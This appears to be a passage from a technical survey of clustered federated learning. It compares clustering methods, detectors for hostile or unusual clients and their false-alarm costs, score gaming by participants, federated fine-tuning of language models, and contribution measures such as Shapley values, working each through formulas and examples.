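4. The server clusters the descriptors with a version of DBSCAN that sets its own radius. It sorts the distances from each client to its second-nearest neighbour and looks for the point where they start to rise steeply. Isolated clients become clusters of one.
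5. Each cluster trains its own model.

With $U$ classes, the descriptor is

$$d = \big[\mu, \sigma^2, \mu_1, \sigma_1^2, \dots, \mu_U, \sigma_U^2\big]$$

where each entry stands for ten numbers. For ten digits that makes 220 numbers, compared with 62,006 parameters in the model.

A new client without labels can compute only $\mu$ and $\sigma^2$. The server assigns it to the cluster whose members' values are closest to its own on average. This would work for newcomers like B, C and E, but a client like D would join A's cluster and receive a model that misclassifies all its pictures. Fenoglio and colleagues acknowledge that no method can detect swapped labels without access to labels, and left such clients out of their tests on newcomers.

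### FLUX against ten other methods

The comparison covered six clustering methods, federated averaging, two methods that personalise a model for each client, and one that adapts a model to unlabelled data. The researchers used the eight levels of severity for the first four datasets below. For CheXpert, a set of chest X-rays, they formed two, four or eight groups by camera view, age and sex. Office-Home has pictures of everyday objects in four styles. The figures are percentage accuracy, except for CheXpert, where they are the area under the ROC curve.

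| Dataset | New clients: best other method | New clients: FLUX | Cluster known: best other method | Cluster known: FLUX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 86.1 | 94.0 | 95.5 | 92.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 69.4 | 81.2 | 81.9 | 79.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 36.6 | 38.7 | 44.7 | 38.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | 39.8 | 41.3 | 44.2 | 41.7 |
| CheXpert | 64.0 | 78.6 | 72.3 | 79.4 |
| Office-Home | 37.9 | 39.2 | 43.5 | 39.2 |

For new clients, FLUX leads by a wide margin on three datasets but by only 1.3 to 2.1 points on the others. The comparison also favours FLUX, because most of the clustering methods have no rule for assigning an unlabelled client to a cluster. Fenoglio and colleagues had these methods average the predictions of all their cluster models, which wastes what each model had learned from its own cluster.

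When the right cluster is known, personalised models do better than FLUX on every dataset except CheXpert. The paper says FLUX matches or beats the best methods on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-100 in this setting, but FLUX's averages are 2.5 to 3 points lower than theirs. FedDrift, a clustering method from 2022, is also slightly ahead of FLUX on Fashion-MNIST and Office-Home. FLUX's main advantage is therefore in assigning new clients to clusters, and the evidence that it finds better groups during training is weaker.

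### Comparing whole distributions

Two datasets can have the same means and variances but different distributions. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2025) compare the full distributions instead in *Clustered Federated Learning via Embedding Distributions*. Their method, EMD-CFL, measures the earth mover's distance (also called the Wasserstein distance) between the clients' embeddings, which are the outputs of a network's inner layers.

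Each pair of clients exchanges embedding models, so that both datasets can pass through the same network. The clients then send the server randomly projected embeddings. Client $c$ accepts client $c'$ if

$$W(Z_c, Z_{c'}) - \tau_c < \epsilon$$

where $W$ is the earth mover's distance and $Z_c$ and $Z_{c'}$ are the two clients' embeddings under $c$'s model. The term $\tau_c$ is the distance between $c$'s own training and validation data, which allows for chance differences between samples. If $\tau_c$ is 0.30 and $\epsilon$ is 0.025, the other client's data must be less than 0.325 away. The server links two clients only if each accepts the other.

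EMD-CFL's embeddings don't include labels, and its theory assumes that the same input has the same correct label for every client. It would therefore put A and D in the same cluster. Every pair of clients exchanges models, so the method is more suitable for hospitals than for phones.

### Scoring clusters against known groups

When researchers know the true groups, they can count how many pairs of clients a method correctly puts together. Zhang and colleagues use the adjusted Rand index, which corrects this count for chance:

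$$\text{ARI} = \frac{S - AB/N}{\frac{1}{2}(A + B) - AB/N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs, $A$ is the number that share a true group, $B$ is the number that share a cluster, and $S$ is the number that share both. Suppose six clients belong to the groups {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5, 6}, and a method returns {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5, 6}. Then $N = 15$, $A = 6$, $B = 7$ and $S = 4$, so the score is 1.2/3.7 ≈ 0.32, although only one client is in the wrong cluster. A perfect result scores 1, random clusters score about 0, and leaving all clients in a single cluster scores 0.

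Zhang and colleagues tested 40 clients with rotated digits, 40 with rotated photographs and 18 with pictures from PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. They gave the other methods the true number of groups or tuned them to produce that number. The table shows the adjusted Rand index.

| Method | Rotated MNIST | Rotated CIFAR-10 | PACS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting method | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
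| IFCA | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| CFL-GP | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| FedClust | 1.00 | −0.01 | 1.00 |
| PACFL | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| EMD-CFL | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Most methods recover the groups of rotated digits, but only EMD-CFL recovers all the groups of rotated photographs. Zhang and colleagues suspect that distances between updates become uninformative in networks with millions of parameters.

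A low score doesn't necessarily mean a bad model. On the rotated photographs, the splitting method scored 0 but reached 90.1% accuracy, the same as federated averaging, so it probably never split the clients. With the correct groups, accuracy was 94.8%. The groups were real, but one model could work fairly well for all of them. Conversely, FedClust found the PACS groups perfectly, but its models reached only 87.6% accuracy, compared with 92.5% for EMD-CFL.

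The true groups are also partly the researchers' choice. In PACS, the model trained on art placed the other three styles relatively close to art. Zhang and colleagues conclude that it is hard to know in advance whether different styles need separate clusters, but the score still penalises any method that merges them.

### The wrong number of clusters

In practice, nobody can tell IFCA how many groups there are. Abdurakhmanova, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024), in *Your Data, My Model*, tested what happens if the number is wrong. They simulated clients with linear models and compared IFCA with a method that needs no clusters. In their method, client 1 tries out a training step on another client's data and measures how much its own loss falls:

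$$r_i = L_1(w) - L_1\big(w - \eta \nabla L_i(w)\big)$$

It then takes the step with the highest reward $r_i$ among a random sample of clients. Suppose client 1's loss is $w^2/2$, the model is at $w = 2$ and the step size $\eta$ is 0.5. A client whose best model is at 1 would move $w$ to 1.5 and get a reward of 0.875. A client whose best model is at 6 would move $w$ to 4 and get a reward of −6.

With two groups and two models, both methods performed about equally well, and IFCA often needed fewer steps. With five groups and only two models, IFCA did much worse. For example, if the five groups' best models are at 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, two models can at best settle at 1 and 6, and only the group at 6 gets its best model. As with mode collapse, you couldn't detect this mismatch from the clients' choices.

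FLUX chooses the number of clusters itself, but it can also choose wrongly. When clients shuffled the labels of eight digits, FLUX reached 70.0% accuracy, while a version given the true number of clusters reached 93.9%. Eight labels can be ordered in so many ways that the ten clients probably had ten different labellings. The true number would then be ten, and a method given that number would only have to put each client in its own cluster. For two of the six datasets, the researchers also slightly adjusted a setting that scales FLUX's clustering radius.

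FIELDING uses the silhouette score, another common way to choose the number. For client $i$, let $a_i$ be its average distance to the rest of its cluster and $b_i$ its average distance to the nearest other cluster. Its score is

$$s_i = \frac{b_i - a_i}{\max(a_i, b_i)}$$

The server tries several numbers of clusters and keeps the one with the highest average score. The score isn't defined for a single cluster, so the server can't use it alone to decide whether to keep all the clients in one cluster.

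### Populations without gaps

Clients with rotated digits form separate groups because no client has images rotated by an in-between angle such as 45 degrees. Age, handwriting and vocabulary vary more gradually. Suppose ten clients' data summaries are the whole numbers from 0 to 9. K-means with two clusters separates 4 from 5 but groups 4 with 0, even though 4 is closer to 5. DBSCAN with a radius of 1 and a minimum of two clients puts all ten clients in one cluster, and with any smaller radius it groups none of them.

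The average silhouette score here is 0.56 for two clusters, 0.47 for three and 0.39 for five, so choosing the highest score would give two clusters. An engineer who saw only this result might conclude that there are two kinds of client, although the line has no gaps. The adjusted Rand index can't be used to detect this mistake because there are no true groups to compare the clusters with.

Two clusters could still be useful in such a population. If each client's best model is at its own number, one shared model at 4.5 has an average squared distance of 8.25 from the clients' best models, and two models at 2 and 7 reduce this to 2. Better accuracy therefore doesn't show that the clusters are real groups. Benchmarks with planted groups test whether a method can find existing gaps, but they don't test whether it also reports groups in data that has no gaps.

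### When the data change

Even correct clusters can go out of date. Drift is difficult to handle in federated learning because clients change at different times, so a change can be large for a few clients and barely visible in the average. Jothimurugesan and colleagues give an example from satellite images of buildings and land use, in which the mix of buildings changed much faster in Africa than in the world as a whole. After a major change in 2014, a global model was 48% accurate in Africa and 66% accurate elsewhere.

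Their method, FedDrift, checks for drift on each client. Whenever new data arrive, the client tests all the current models on them. It reports drift if even the best model's loss has risen by more than a threshold $\delta$:

$$\min_m \ell_m^{\text{new}} > \min_m \ell_m^{\text{old}} + \delta$$

The client then starts a model of its own. If there is no drift, it joins the cluster whose model has the lowest loss. The server later merges clusters whose models work well on each other's data. If $L_{ij}$ is the loss of model $i$ on cluster $j$'s data, the distance between the clusters is

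$$D(i,j) = \max(L_{ij} - L_{ii},\; L_{ji} - L_{jj},\; 0)$$

The server keeps merging the closest pair of clusters until every distance is at least $\delta$. Suppose model 1 has a loss of 0.20 on its own cluster's data and 0.25 on cluster 2's, while model 2 has a loss of 0.30 on its own cluster's data and 0.33 on cluster 1's. The distance is 0.05, the larger of the two increases in loss, so with $\delta = 0.1$ the server merges the clusters.

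In a test with ten clients and four conflicting versions of a digit task, FedDrift averaged 93.8% accuracy. A simpler version, which gives all newly drifted clients one shared model, reached 90.7%, and a version given the true groups reached 94.3%. None of the earlier methods exceeded 83.0%. With only two versions of a task, IFCA (using only recent data) was slightly ahead of FedDrift on two of four datasets. On the satellite images, with five world regions as clients, FedDrift reached 64.8%, compared with 61.8% for the simpler version and 58.9% for the best earlier method.

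In 2014, FedDrift moved Africa into Oceania's cluster instead of creating a new model for it. Two years later, it gave Africa its own model. Africa joined Oceania's cluster because Oceania's model fit its new images best, which doesn't mean that the two regions had the same buildings. Drift that leaves the loss unchanged doesn't affect the clusters.

Clustering by loss can also separate clients that label data in the same way. A model trained mostly on one client's shoes does badly on another client's shirts, even if both clients agree about what a shirt is. *Classifier Clustering and Feature Alignment for Federated Learning under Distributed Concept Drift* (2024) reports that FedDrift correctly merged models on Fashion-MNIST when clients had similar mixtures of classes. When the mixtures were very uneven, it failed to merge models for clients that labelled pictures in the same way.

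### Moving single clients or regrouping everyone

FedDrift has to send every model to every client, whereas FIELDING usually needs only each client's label proportions. If a client goes from 80% houses and 20% churches to 60% and 40%, its proportions have changed by a total of 0.4. Clients that detect a change send their new proportions, and the server moves each of these clients to the nearest cluster and recalculates the cluster centres. If any centre has moved by more than a third of the average distance between centres, the server regroups all the clients from scratch.

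Li and colleagues use this two-stage rule because neither stage works well alone. In satellite images from 302 regions, many clients' data changed at around the same time. Moving clients one by one left clusters that were more mixed than the whole population. Regrouping all clients after every change kept clusters uniform, but accuracy fluctuated and was sometimes 5% lower than with the two-stage rule.

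FIELDING improved final accuracy by 5.9% on the satellite images and 1.9% and 3.4% on two sets of street video. Two earlier clustering methods gained at most 0.9% over a single global model. In a smaller test with 50 clients, FIELDING's final accuracy was 2.5% higher than FedDrift's. When all the satellite images were available from the start and nothing changed, the gain was larger, at 9.2%, so much of the benefit probably comes from clustering itself rather than from responding to drift.

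These experiments used label proportions, which would miss a client like D that starts swapping its labels. FIELDING can use gradients instead, but Li and colleagues say this adds significant overhead. They also note that reporting any of these summaries raises privacy concerns.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A convincing test would use real clients, such as hospitals, with recorded differences that the server can't see. The records might include scanner models, patients' ages and each hospital's rules for labelling images. Researchers could then check whether the clusters match any of these differences, and whether the clusters stay the same when training starts from different random parameters. CheXpert includes some records like these, but the FLUX experiments used them to create the clients. This guaranteed sharp groups, whereas real hospitals treat patients of all ages,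 in different proportions.

The test would also have to measure compatibility separately, by training clients together and apart or by using a reward like the one Abdurakhmanova and colleagues propose. Measuring compatibility doesn't require true groups, so it would also work for clients that vary gradually. If clusters matched the scanners but hospitals with different scanners lost nothing by sharing a model, the clusters would describe the data accurately, but there would be no reason to split the hospitals up.

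## Can an unusual honest client be told from a hostile one?

A misleading cluster does more harm when the server uses it to decide whose updates to discard. An unusual update may come from rare data, a technical fault or an attack. According to *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020), the server should ignore a "weird" update from an attacker, but one from an honest client with rare data may be especially valuable, and the server can't tell which it has received.

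### Why updates alone can't settle it

If two clients send the same updates, any rule that uses only updates must treat them the same way, even if it compares their whole histories. In the earlier example, 19 clients have the loss $w^2/2$ and one sends the gradient $w - 4$. If that client is honest, the best shared model is at $w = 0.2$. If it is hostile, the best model for the others is at $w = 0$. The server receives the same gradients in both cases, so any such rule produces the same model in both. In at least one case, that model is at least 0.1 from the best one, however many rounds of training are run.

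Karimireddy and colleagues proved a general version. Let $\delta$ be the largest share of clients that may be hostile, and $\zeta^2$ the average squared distance between an honest client's gradient and the honest average. If every loss has a curvature of at least $\mu$, then for any training algorithm there are cases in which its expected loss exceeds the best possible loss by at least a constant times

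$$\frac{\delta \zeta^2}{\mu}$$

In the example, $\delta$ is 0.05, $\mu$ is 1 and $\zeta^2$ is 0.76 if all 20 clients are honest, which gives 0.038. An error of 0.1 in $w$ raises the loss by 0.005, about an eighth of 0.038.

The limit disappears if honest clients all have the same gradients. *Optimal Byzantine-resilient Federated Learning with User-level Differential Privacy* (2026) makes the similar point that a hostile client can't deviate without standing out when honest clients are almost indistinguishable. The limit can also disappear if the honest clients are congruent, because a client that keeps sending large updates after their gradients have shrunk is easy to notice. The honest clients that are hardest to tell from hostile ones are therefore those that most need their own model.

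Attackers who know how a defence works can also keep their updates within the normal spread of honest ones, as *Fairis* (2026) points out.

### A fault with no faulty client

Unusual updates can also appear when every client is honest and all their data are alike. In *Diagnosing Machine Learning Problems in Federated Learning Systems*, Bogacka, Danilenka and Wasielewska-Michniewska (2023) shuffled images of German traffic signs and divided them equally among 100 simulated clients learning to recognise the signs. In one arrangement, the clients formed five groups of 20. Each group had an intermediate server that combined its clients' models often and exchanged results with the main server less often.

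Accuracy sometimes dropped suddenly. The researchers plotted the loss for each group and traced a spike to one of them. The spike began at step 201, when the main server combined all the models, and started to fall after the server next combined them, at step 221. The weights of that group's clients also changed unusually fast during this period. The cause was exploding gradients, which grow exponentially as they pass backwards through a network's layers. Training became much smoother once the researchers capped the gradients.

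A server looking for attackers might have found 20 clients with abnormal updates and removed them. That would have discarded a fifth of the data without fixing the real cause, the training settings. Grouping the clients helped diagnose the problem, but the groups were based on the network's layout rather than on the similarity of the updates. Bogacka and colleagues point out that tools designed to find badly performing clients often miss problems in the model or its training settings.

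### SafeFL's artificial probe set

A server can get more evidence by testing the clients' models, but it may have no suitable examples. Dou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Malicious Clients Detection in Federated Learning*, propose a method called SafeFL that creates a probe set from past global models:

1. In the first 25 or 30 rounds, the server clusters the clients' models with k-means and averages only the largest cluster. It stores the resulting global models.
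2. It creates 100 artificial examples. It then picks two stored models 15 rounds apart, trains the earlier one on these examples, and adjusts the examples to bring the result closer to the later model. It repeats this thousands of times with different pairs.
3. In every later round, it measures the loss of each client's model on the artificial examples.
4. It leaves out clients with suspicious losses for that round only.

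In the second step, the server looks for inputs $X$ and labels $Y$ that minimize

$$\lVert \hat{w}(X, Y) - w_{t+15} \rVert^2$$

where $\hat{w}(X,Y)$ is the model it gets by training $w_t$ on the artificial examples. The examples don't have to resemble the clients' data, as long as honest and hostile models have different losses on them.

SafeFL has two variants. Suppose five clients' models have losses of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 5.0. The median variant discards every model with a loss above the median, so it drops the last two. The clustering variant groups the losses and keeps the largest group, so it would probably drop only the last. Neither variant can show why that loss is 5.0. The method also relies on an honest majority in both of its clustering steps. If the server excludes a hospital with unusual patients in the first rounds, the artificial examples may reflect little of that hospital's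 data, and its models may then look suspicious for the rest of training.

### False alarms when nobody is attacking

Dou and colleagues also tested detectors on populations with no hostile clients, so every mistake was a false alarm. The table shows the percentage of clients that each detector classified correctly, and the accuracy of the final model on CIFAR-10. FEMNIST is the handwriting dataset.

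| Detector | Correct, CIFAR-10 (%) | Correct, FEMNIST (%) | Model accuracy, CIFAR-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | 57 | 61 | 72 |
| FLDetector | 65 | 63 | 77 |
| FLTrust | 82 | 89 | 81 |
| DeepSight | 100 | 93 | 75 |
| SafeFL, median | 94 | 92 | 81 |
| SafeFL, clustering | 100 | 100 | 84 |

FLAME flagged 43% of honest clients on CIFAR-10, which is close to the most it can flag because it always keeps a cluster of more than half the clients. With no attack taking place, its accuracy was 13 percentage points below the 85% that plain averaging reached. Some of that loss may come from the noise that FLAME adds. DeepSight lost 10 points without flagging anyone, perhaps because it also clips updates.

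SafeFL reports this comparison, but some of its figures are hard to reconcile. It describes the median variant as flagging half of the clients in every round, however close their losses are. That variant should therefore classify only about half of the clients correctly when all are honest, but the reported figure is 94%.

The false alarm and miss rate columns also appear to be swapped in the table of results under attack, where 30% of clients were hostile. Against one attack on CIFAR-10, the table gives FLAME a false alarm rate of 9%, a miss rate of 28% and an accuracy of 78%. Those error rates would give an accuracy of 0.7 × 0.91 + 0.3 × 0.72 = 85%. Swapping them gives 0.7 × 0.72 + 0.3 × 0.91 = 78%, as reported. The same correction works for other rows.

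With the columns swapped, FLAME flagged 16% to 28% of honest clients across six attacks on CIFAR-10, and SafeFL's clustering variant flagged 0% to 6%. DeepSight flagged 12% to 20%, although it had flagged no clients when there was no attack. Testing a detector without attackers is therefore not enough to establish its false alarm rate.

When 30% of clients are hostile, a detector that never flags anyone is 70% accurate, so that is the baseline for the accuracies under attack. When each client held only three classes of pictures, FLAME scored between 67% and 81%, so it was sometimes less accurate than flagging no one. SafeFL's clustering variant scored between 92% and 99%.

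None of these averages shows which honest clients the server leaves out. A false alarm rate of 43% could mean that each of the 100 clients misses 43% of the rounds, or that the same 43 clients never contribute. Dou and colleagues checked the final model for bias by comparing odd-numbered with even-numbered classes, which wouldn't show whether the server kept excluding the same clients.

### FL-CLEANER and the gap between clients

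*FL-CLEANER* (Ben Ghali, Coatrieux and Bellafqira, 2025) reports a false alarm rate below 1% when there is no attack, on images of handwritten digits and clothing. The server holds 250 labelled images. Before federated training starts, it trains a copy of the model on these images and records its layers' outputs at several stages. It then trains a second network, an autoencoder, to compress and reconstruct those outputs. During federated training, the server runs every client's model on the same images and measures how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the outputs. A large error suggests that the client's model processes the images abnormally.

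Earlier methods of this kind often flagged every client whose error was above the average. Ben Ghali and colleagues point out that this flags almost half of the clients when all are honest. In FL-CLEANER, the server instead sorts the errors and accepts clients from the lowest error upward, stopping when the jump to the next error exceeds 30% of the whole range. If the errors are 1, 1.2, 1.5, 2 and 9, the range is 8 and the largest permitted jump is 2.4, so the server rejects only the last client.

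The tests used 100 clients, half of whom took part in each round. Their data were non-IID, and in one version each client had data from only two classes. With 30% of clients hostile, the method blocked every attacker in four kinds of attack meant to ruin the model and flagged no honest clients. These attacks were fairly crude, such as reversing the update or multiplying it by ten.

The rule would need a different setting for small groups. With four hospitals, the three jumps between the lowest error and the highest add up to the whole range, so at least one must be a third of it or more. A limit of 30% would therefore exclude at least one hospital in every round, unless all four errors were equal. With 50 clients in a round, no jump has to be that large, though one isolated honest client could still create one.

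The server's images came from the same test set as the images used to measure accuracy, so they probably represented the clients' data well. Results for rival methods also depend heavily on the set-up. Under the same type of backdoor attack on handwritten digits, a model protected by FLAME was 95% accurate in the SafeFL experiments but only 9.8% accurate here, no better than guessing. The two teams divided the data differently and trained for different numbers of rounds.

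### Why most flagged clients may be honest

Even a low false alarm rate can produce mostly false alarms if attackers are rare. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 clients are hostile, and a detector catches 95% of hostile clients and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. On average it flags 9.5 hostile clients and 49.5 honest ones, so the share of flagged clients who are hostile is

$$\frac{0.95 \times 10}{0.95 \times 10 + 0.05 \times 990} = \frac{9.5}{59} \approx 16\%$$

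The next table keeps the detection rate at 95% and varies the other two figures.

| Hostile clients among 1,000 | False alarm rate | Honest clients flagged | Share of flagged clients who are hostile |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43% | 426 | 2% |
| 10 | 5% | 49.5 | 16% |
| 10 | 1% | 9.9 | 49% |
| 300 | 5% | 35 | 89% |

The last row uses the same share of attackers as the main tests of both SafeFL and FL-CLEANER. The same detector looks reliable at that share but unreliable when 1% of clients are hostile.

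Requiring several flags before acting would help if the errors were independent, but an honest client with rare data stands out for the same reason every time. With independent errors, requiring three flags in a row would cut a 5% false alarm rate to about 0.01%, and the server would wrongly accuse an honest client in only about one of every eight such populations. If the same 49 or 50 clients trigger the alarm in each round, requiring three flags clears none of them.

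Treating a flag as a reason to investigate therefore makes sense. A hospital consortium can ask the flagged member about its scanners, software and labels. The operator of a phone system usually can't contact a particular phone, so it has to decide whether to keep the update, limit its influence or discard it.

### The honest clients at greatest risk

Some honest clients are more likely than others to be mistaken for attackers. *Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) warns that anomaly detection and reputation scores can misclassify clients with non-IID data as adversaries. Filters that reject long updates are a particular risk to small groups, because their gradients tend to be longer once training settles on a model that suits the majority.

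*FUSE* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured this in a federated learning system designed to help poorly served clients. Each client multiplies its update by its loss, which gives more influence to clients for whom the model works badly and makes long updates a normal result of the design. Ten honest clients and four hostile ones took part in each round. Among the fifth of honest updates with the highest losses, the paper counted how often each of three methods rejected an update.

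H-nobs filters updates by length. BOBA checks whether an update could come from a plausible mixture of classes, but doesn't account for the extra scaling. FUSE is the researchers' own method. The ranges cover four datasets, and the middle column gives the result for the attack that led to the most rejections.

| Method | High-loss honest updates rejected (%) | Under the worst attack (%) | Hostile updates rejected (%) |
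|---|---|---|---|
| H-nobs | 22–36 | 70–92 | 61–69 |
| BOBA | 0–6 | 0–22 | 14–37 |
| FUSE | 0–10 | 0–68 | 86–99.8 |

FUSE checks an update's length and direction separately. The server holds 20 trusted examples of each class and computes the update each class would produce alone. Suppose these updates are (1, 0) for class A and (0, 1) for class B. A client with 90% A and 10% B would send (0.9, 0.1), or (2.7, 0.3) if its loss is 3. Both are positive mixtures of the two class updates. An update of (−2, 1) isn't, because it would need a negative amount of A. The server first rejects updates whose amounts add up to far more than the median, then rejects those that fit no positive mixture.

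This works much better than a length limit, but the theory assumes that clients differ only in how much of each class they have. It doesn't cover a hospital whose scanner makes the same disease look different, or one that labels images by other rules. On news articles, FUSE caught none of the hostile updates in one attack, and at worst it rejected 68% of the honest updates with high loss. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their two tests can't prove that an update is malicious if it has a normal size and looks like a plausible mixture.

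The operator also has to tell the server how many hostile clients to expect. In a test on handwritten digits, Sun and colleagues kept this setting at four while reducing the actual number to zero. The server rejected honest clients to make up the difference. In the worst case, it kept only 61% of the honest clients' fairness weight, down from 84%. Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who monitored only accuracy would not notice the loss.

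Aggregation rules that never label a client hostile can do similar damage. Karimireddy and colleagues trained a model on handwritten digits with 20 honest clients, making each successive digit rarer than the one before. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy, Krum 89.9% and the median 80.4%. They explain that the Krum and median models learned only the two or three most common digits. Accuracy stayed that high because those digits made up most of the data.

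One remedy, bucketing, averages random pairs of updates before applying the robust rule. This makes the inputs more alike, and it raised accuracy to 93.3% for Krum and 95.6% for the median. But one hostile client corrupts its whole pair. With 2 attackers among 20 clients, up to 2 of the 10 pairs are corrupted, so the hostile share can double from 10% to 20%. A different rule, which shortens distant updates instead of discarding them, reached 98.8% accuracy without bucketing. It limits what an attacker can do in one round and still lets a client with rare data contribute.

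### Clients who game the score

Some clients are neither honest nor attackers in the usual sense. *Gaming and Cooperation in Federated Learning* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2025) analyses participants who raise the score the server measures without making the model more useful. A company paid by its results on a public benchmark might train for that benchmark and neglect rare cases. Its updates needn't be outliers, and a server that trusts models with low loss on a probe set might even favour them.

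Kim and colleagues define gaming by two changes. If a client switches to a new strategy, $\Delta M$ is the resulting change in the measured score and $\Delta W$ is the change in the model's real value to its users. The client is gaming if

$$\Delta M > 0 \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta W \le 0$$

The price of gaming is the share of the model's value lost compared with honest participation. If gaming reduces the value from 0.90 to 0.72, the price is 20%. The practical difficulty is that the server can observe $M$ but not $W$.

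Penalties can deter gaming only if gaming triggers audits more often than honest behaviour does. Suppose honest training earns a client 6 points with a 10% risk of a penalty, while gaming earns 10 points with a 50% risk. With a 10-point penalty, both average 5 points (6 − 0.1 × 10 and 10 − 0.5 × 10), so any larger penalty makes gaming the worse choice. But if an honest client with unusual data also has a 50% risk, it loses as many points to penalties on average as a client that games the score.

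Heavy penalties can also discourage useful cooperation, such as hospitals pooling their audits. If cooperation earns 7 points with a 30% risk, it stops being worthwhile at a penalty of 5, well below the penalty needed to stop gaming. Kim and colleagues state that the penalty needed to stop gaming is never higher than the one that ends all beneficial cooperation, but this example shows that their assumptions don't guarantee it. There may therefore be no penalty that stops gaming and preserves beneficial cooperation.

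### Fine-tuning language models

Researchers have recently begun to test detectors on language models that clients fine-tune together. Many of these systems use LoRA, which leaves the original model unchanged and trains a small set of additional weights. *Safe-FedLLM* (2026) trains a simple classifier in advance on labelled examples of benign and malicious LoRA updates, then uses it to screen clients, so the server doesn't have to assume that the largest group is honest. But the classifier stays fixed during federated training, so how it classifies an honest client with unusual text probably depends on whether its examples included anything similar.

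Screening clients too early can make the trained model worse. *FedLNS* (2026) screens them using signatures from their models' normalisation layers, which it collects in a bank. With non-IID data and 40% of clients hostile, it compared screening from the start with waiting until the bank had reached 75% coverage. Waiting reduced perplexity from 1,920 to 1,699 for a GPT model, from 1,515 to 1,079 for BERT, and from 5,267 to 759 for a LLaMA model, although the 5,267 figure varied enormously between runs. All of these perplexities are very high, so even the better models predicted text poorly.

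*Federated LoRA Fine-Tuning for LLMs via Collaborative Alignment* (2026) tests the problem more directly by placing one contaminated client among nine honest ones. All the clients train a model to copy sequences of symbols, but the contaminated client has learned a mismatched version of the task. The honest clients have identical tasks in one setting, while in the other they follow the same copying rule with different sequence lengths and symbol frequencies. Comparing the two settings can show whether a method treats harmless variety as contamination, though copying symbols is far simpler than learning from real conversations.

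With real conversations, the distinction between honest and hostile clients can itself be unclear. *FedDetox* (2026) studies "unaware" clients, whose devices hold toxic text that they pass on to the model without meaning to. Someone who plants the same text on purpose could send the same update. The paper also cites earlier findings that robust averaging fails to stop clients from weakening a model's safety training with harmful instructions. It instead cleans the data on each device before training, so nobody has to judge a client's intentions. The filter has to be small enough to run on the device and still detect subtle cases, and a hostile client could turn it off.

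## What do clusters explain about the shared model?

Suppose the global model suddenly gets worse at reading one kind of scan, a few rounds after four hospitals began to form their own cluster. Whether the cluster explains the decline depends on the question. People who ask for an explanation of training may be asking any of four questions, each of which needs different evidence.

| Question | Evidence that would answer it |
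|---|---|
| Which clients are alike? | A measure of similarity between clients |
| When do they diverge? | The same measure, repeated over several rounds |
| How much did each one change the global model? | A comparison with a model trained without that client or cluster |
| Why does the model give a particular output? | Tests of which inputs and neurons produce that output |

Researchers can answer only the first question directly from a cluster. Repeating the measurement every round helps with the second. For the other two, a cluster can at most help them decide what to test.

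### Two examples with ten clients

Ten clients with equal amounts of data train a model with a single parameter. In one round, six clients send an update of +1 and four send −1.5. The updates average to zero, so the parameter doesn't change, and anyone watching only the global model would think nothing had happened. Clustering the updates reveals the two groups, but not how much each group affects the global model. To measure that, the server has to recompute the average without some of the clients.

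| Clients left out | Average push |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| One of the six | −0.11 |
| One of the four | +0.17 |
| All four | +1 |
| All six | −1.5 |

Both groups have a large effect, although the net change in this round is zero. The table covers only one round. If the four clients left permanently, the updates from the other six would shrink as the parameter approached the value that suits them. The table also doesn't show whether +1 would be an improvement, which depends on how well the resulting model performs.

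Now suppose that ten identical clients all push by +1. The average is +1, and it is still +1 if any one of them leaves. Testing the clients one at a time would suggest that none of them matters, yet without all ten the parameter wouldn't move. Here a cluster is useful, because it shows which clients to remove together. (The answer also depends on what "removing" means. If the server subtracts one client's share without averaging again, the push falls to 0.9.)

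Some contribution scores compare updates instead of removing clients. *On the Fragility of Contribution Score Computation in Federated Learning* (2025) describes one that favours clients whose updates consistently align with the global update. Such a score would be very unstable in the first example. If the six clients pushed by 1.01, the average would be slightly positive, so their cosine similarity to it would be 1 and that of the other four would be −1. If the six pushed by 0.99, all ten scores would reverse.

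### Leave-one-out and Shapley values

Let $u(S)$ be the performance of a model trained only by the clients in the set $S$, such as its accuracy on test images. The simplest measure of contribution, leave-one-out, compares the full set $N$ with the set that lacks client $i$:

$$\text{LOO}(i) = u(N) - u(N \setminus \{i\})$$

The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, averages the difference a client makes over all the sets it could join. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) gives the formula for $n$ clients:

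$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big(u(S \cup \{i\}) - u(S)\big)$$

The fraction is the probability that exactly the clients in $S$ come before client $i$ if all $n$ join in random order.

Suppose hospitals A and B have the same data and hospital C has different data. The table shows how many percentage points each combination gains over guessing.

| A | B | C | A and B | A and C | B and C | All three |
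|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 60 | 42 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 |

Leave-one-out gives A and B a score of 90 − 90 = 0 each, and C a score of 90 − 60 = 30. A and B get nothing because each makes the other redundant. For the Shapley value with three clients, the fraction is 1/3 when $S$ is empty or contains both other clients, and 1/6 when it contains one of them:

$$\phi_A = \frac{60}{3} + \frac{60-60}{6} + \frac{90-42}{6} + \frac{90-90}{3} = 28$$

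B also gets 28, and C gets 34. The three values add up to 90, the full gain. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) lists this as one of four fairness properties. Two others are that clients who contribute equally get equal scores and that a client who never adds anything gets zero. In the example with ten identical clients, each gets a tenth of the credit.

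When the server calculates Shapley values round by round, clients it didn't select get no credit for that round. *A Survey of Federated Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2023) warns that clients with identical data may therefore get different scores.

Calculating each client's contribution exactly requires a training run for every possible set of clients, or 1,023 runs for ten clients and more than a billion for 30. A faster method reuses the updates from a single run and averages different subsets of them in each round. Another samples some of the possible orders in which clients could be added. The method in *Owen Sampling Accelerates Contribution Estimation in Federated Learning* (2025) needs only an evaluation set on the server and the models that clients already send.

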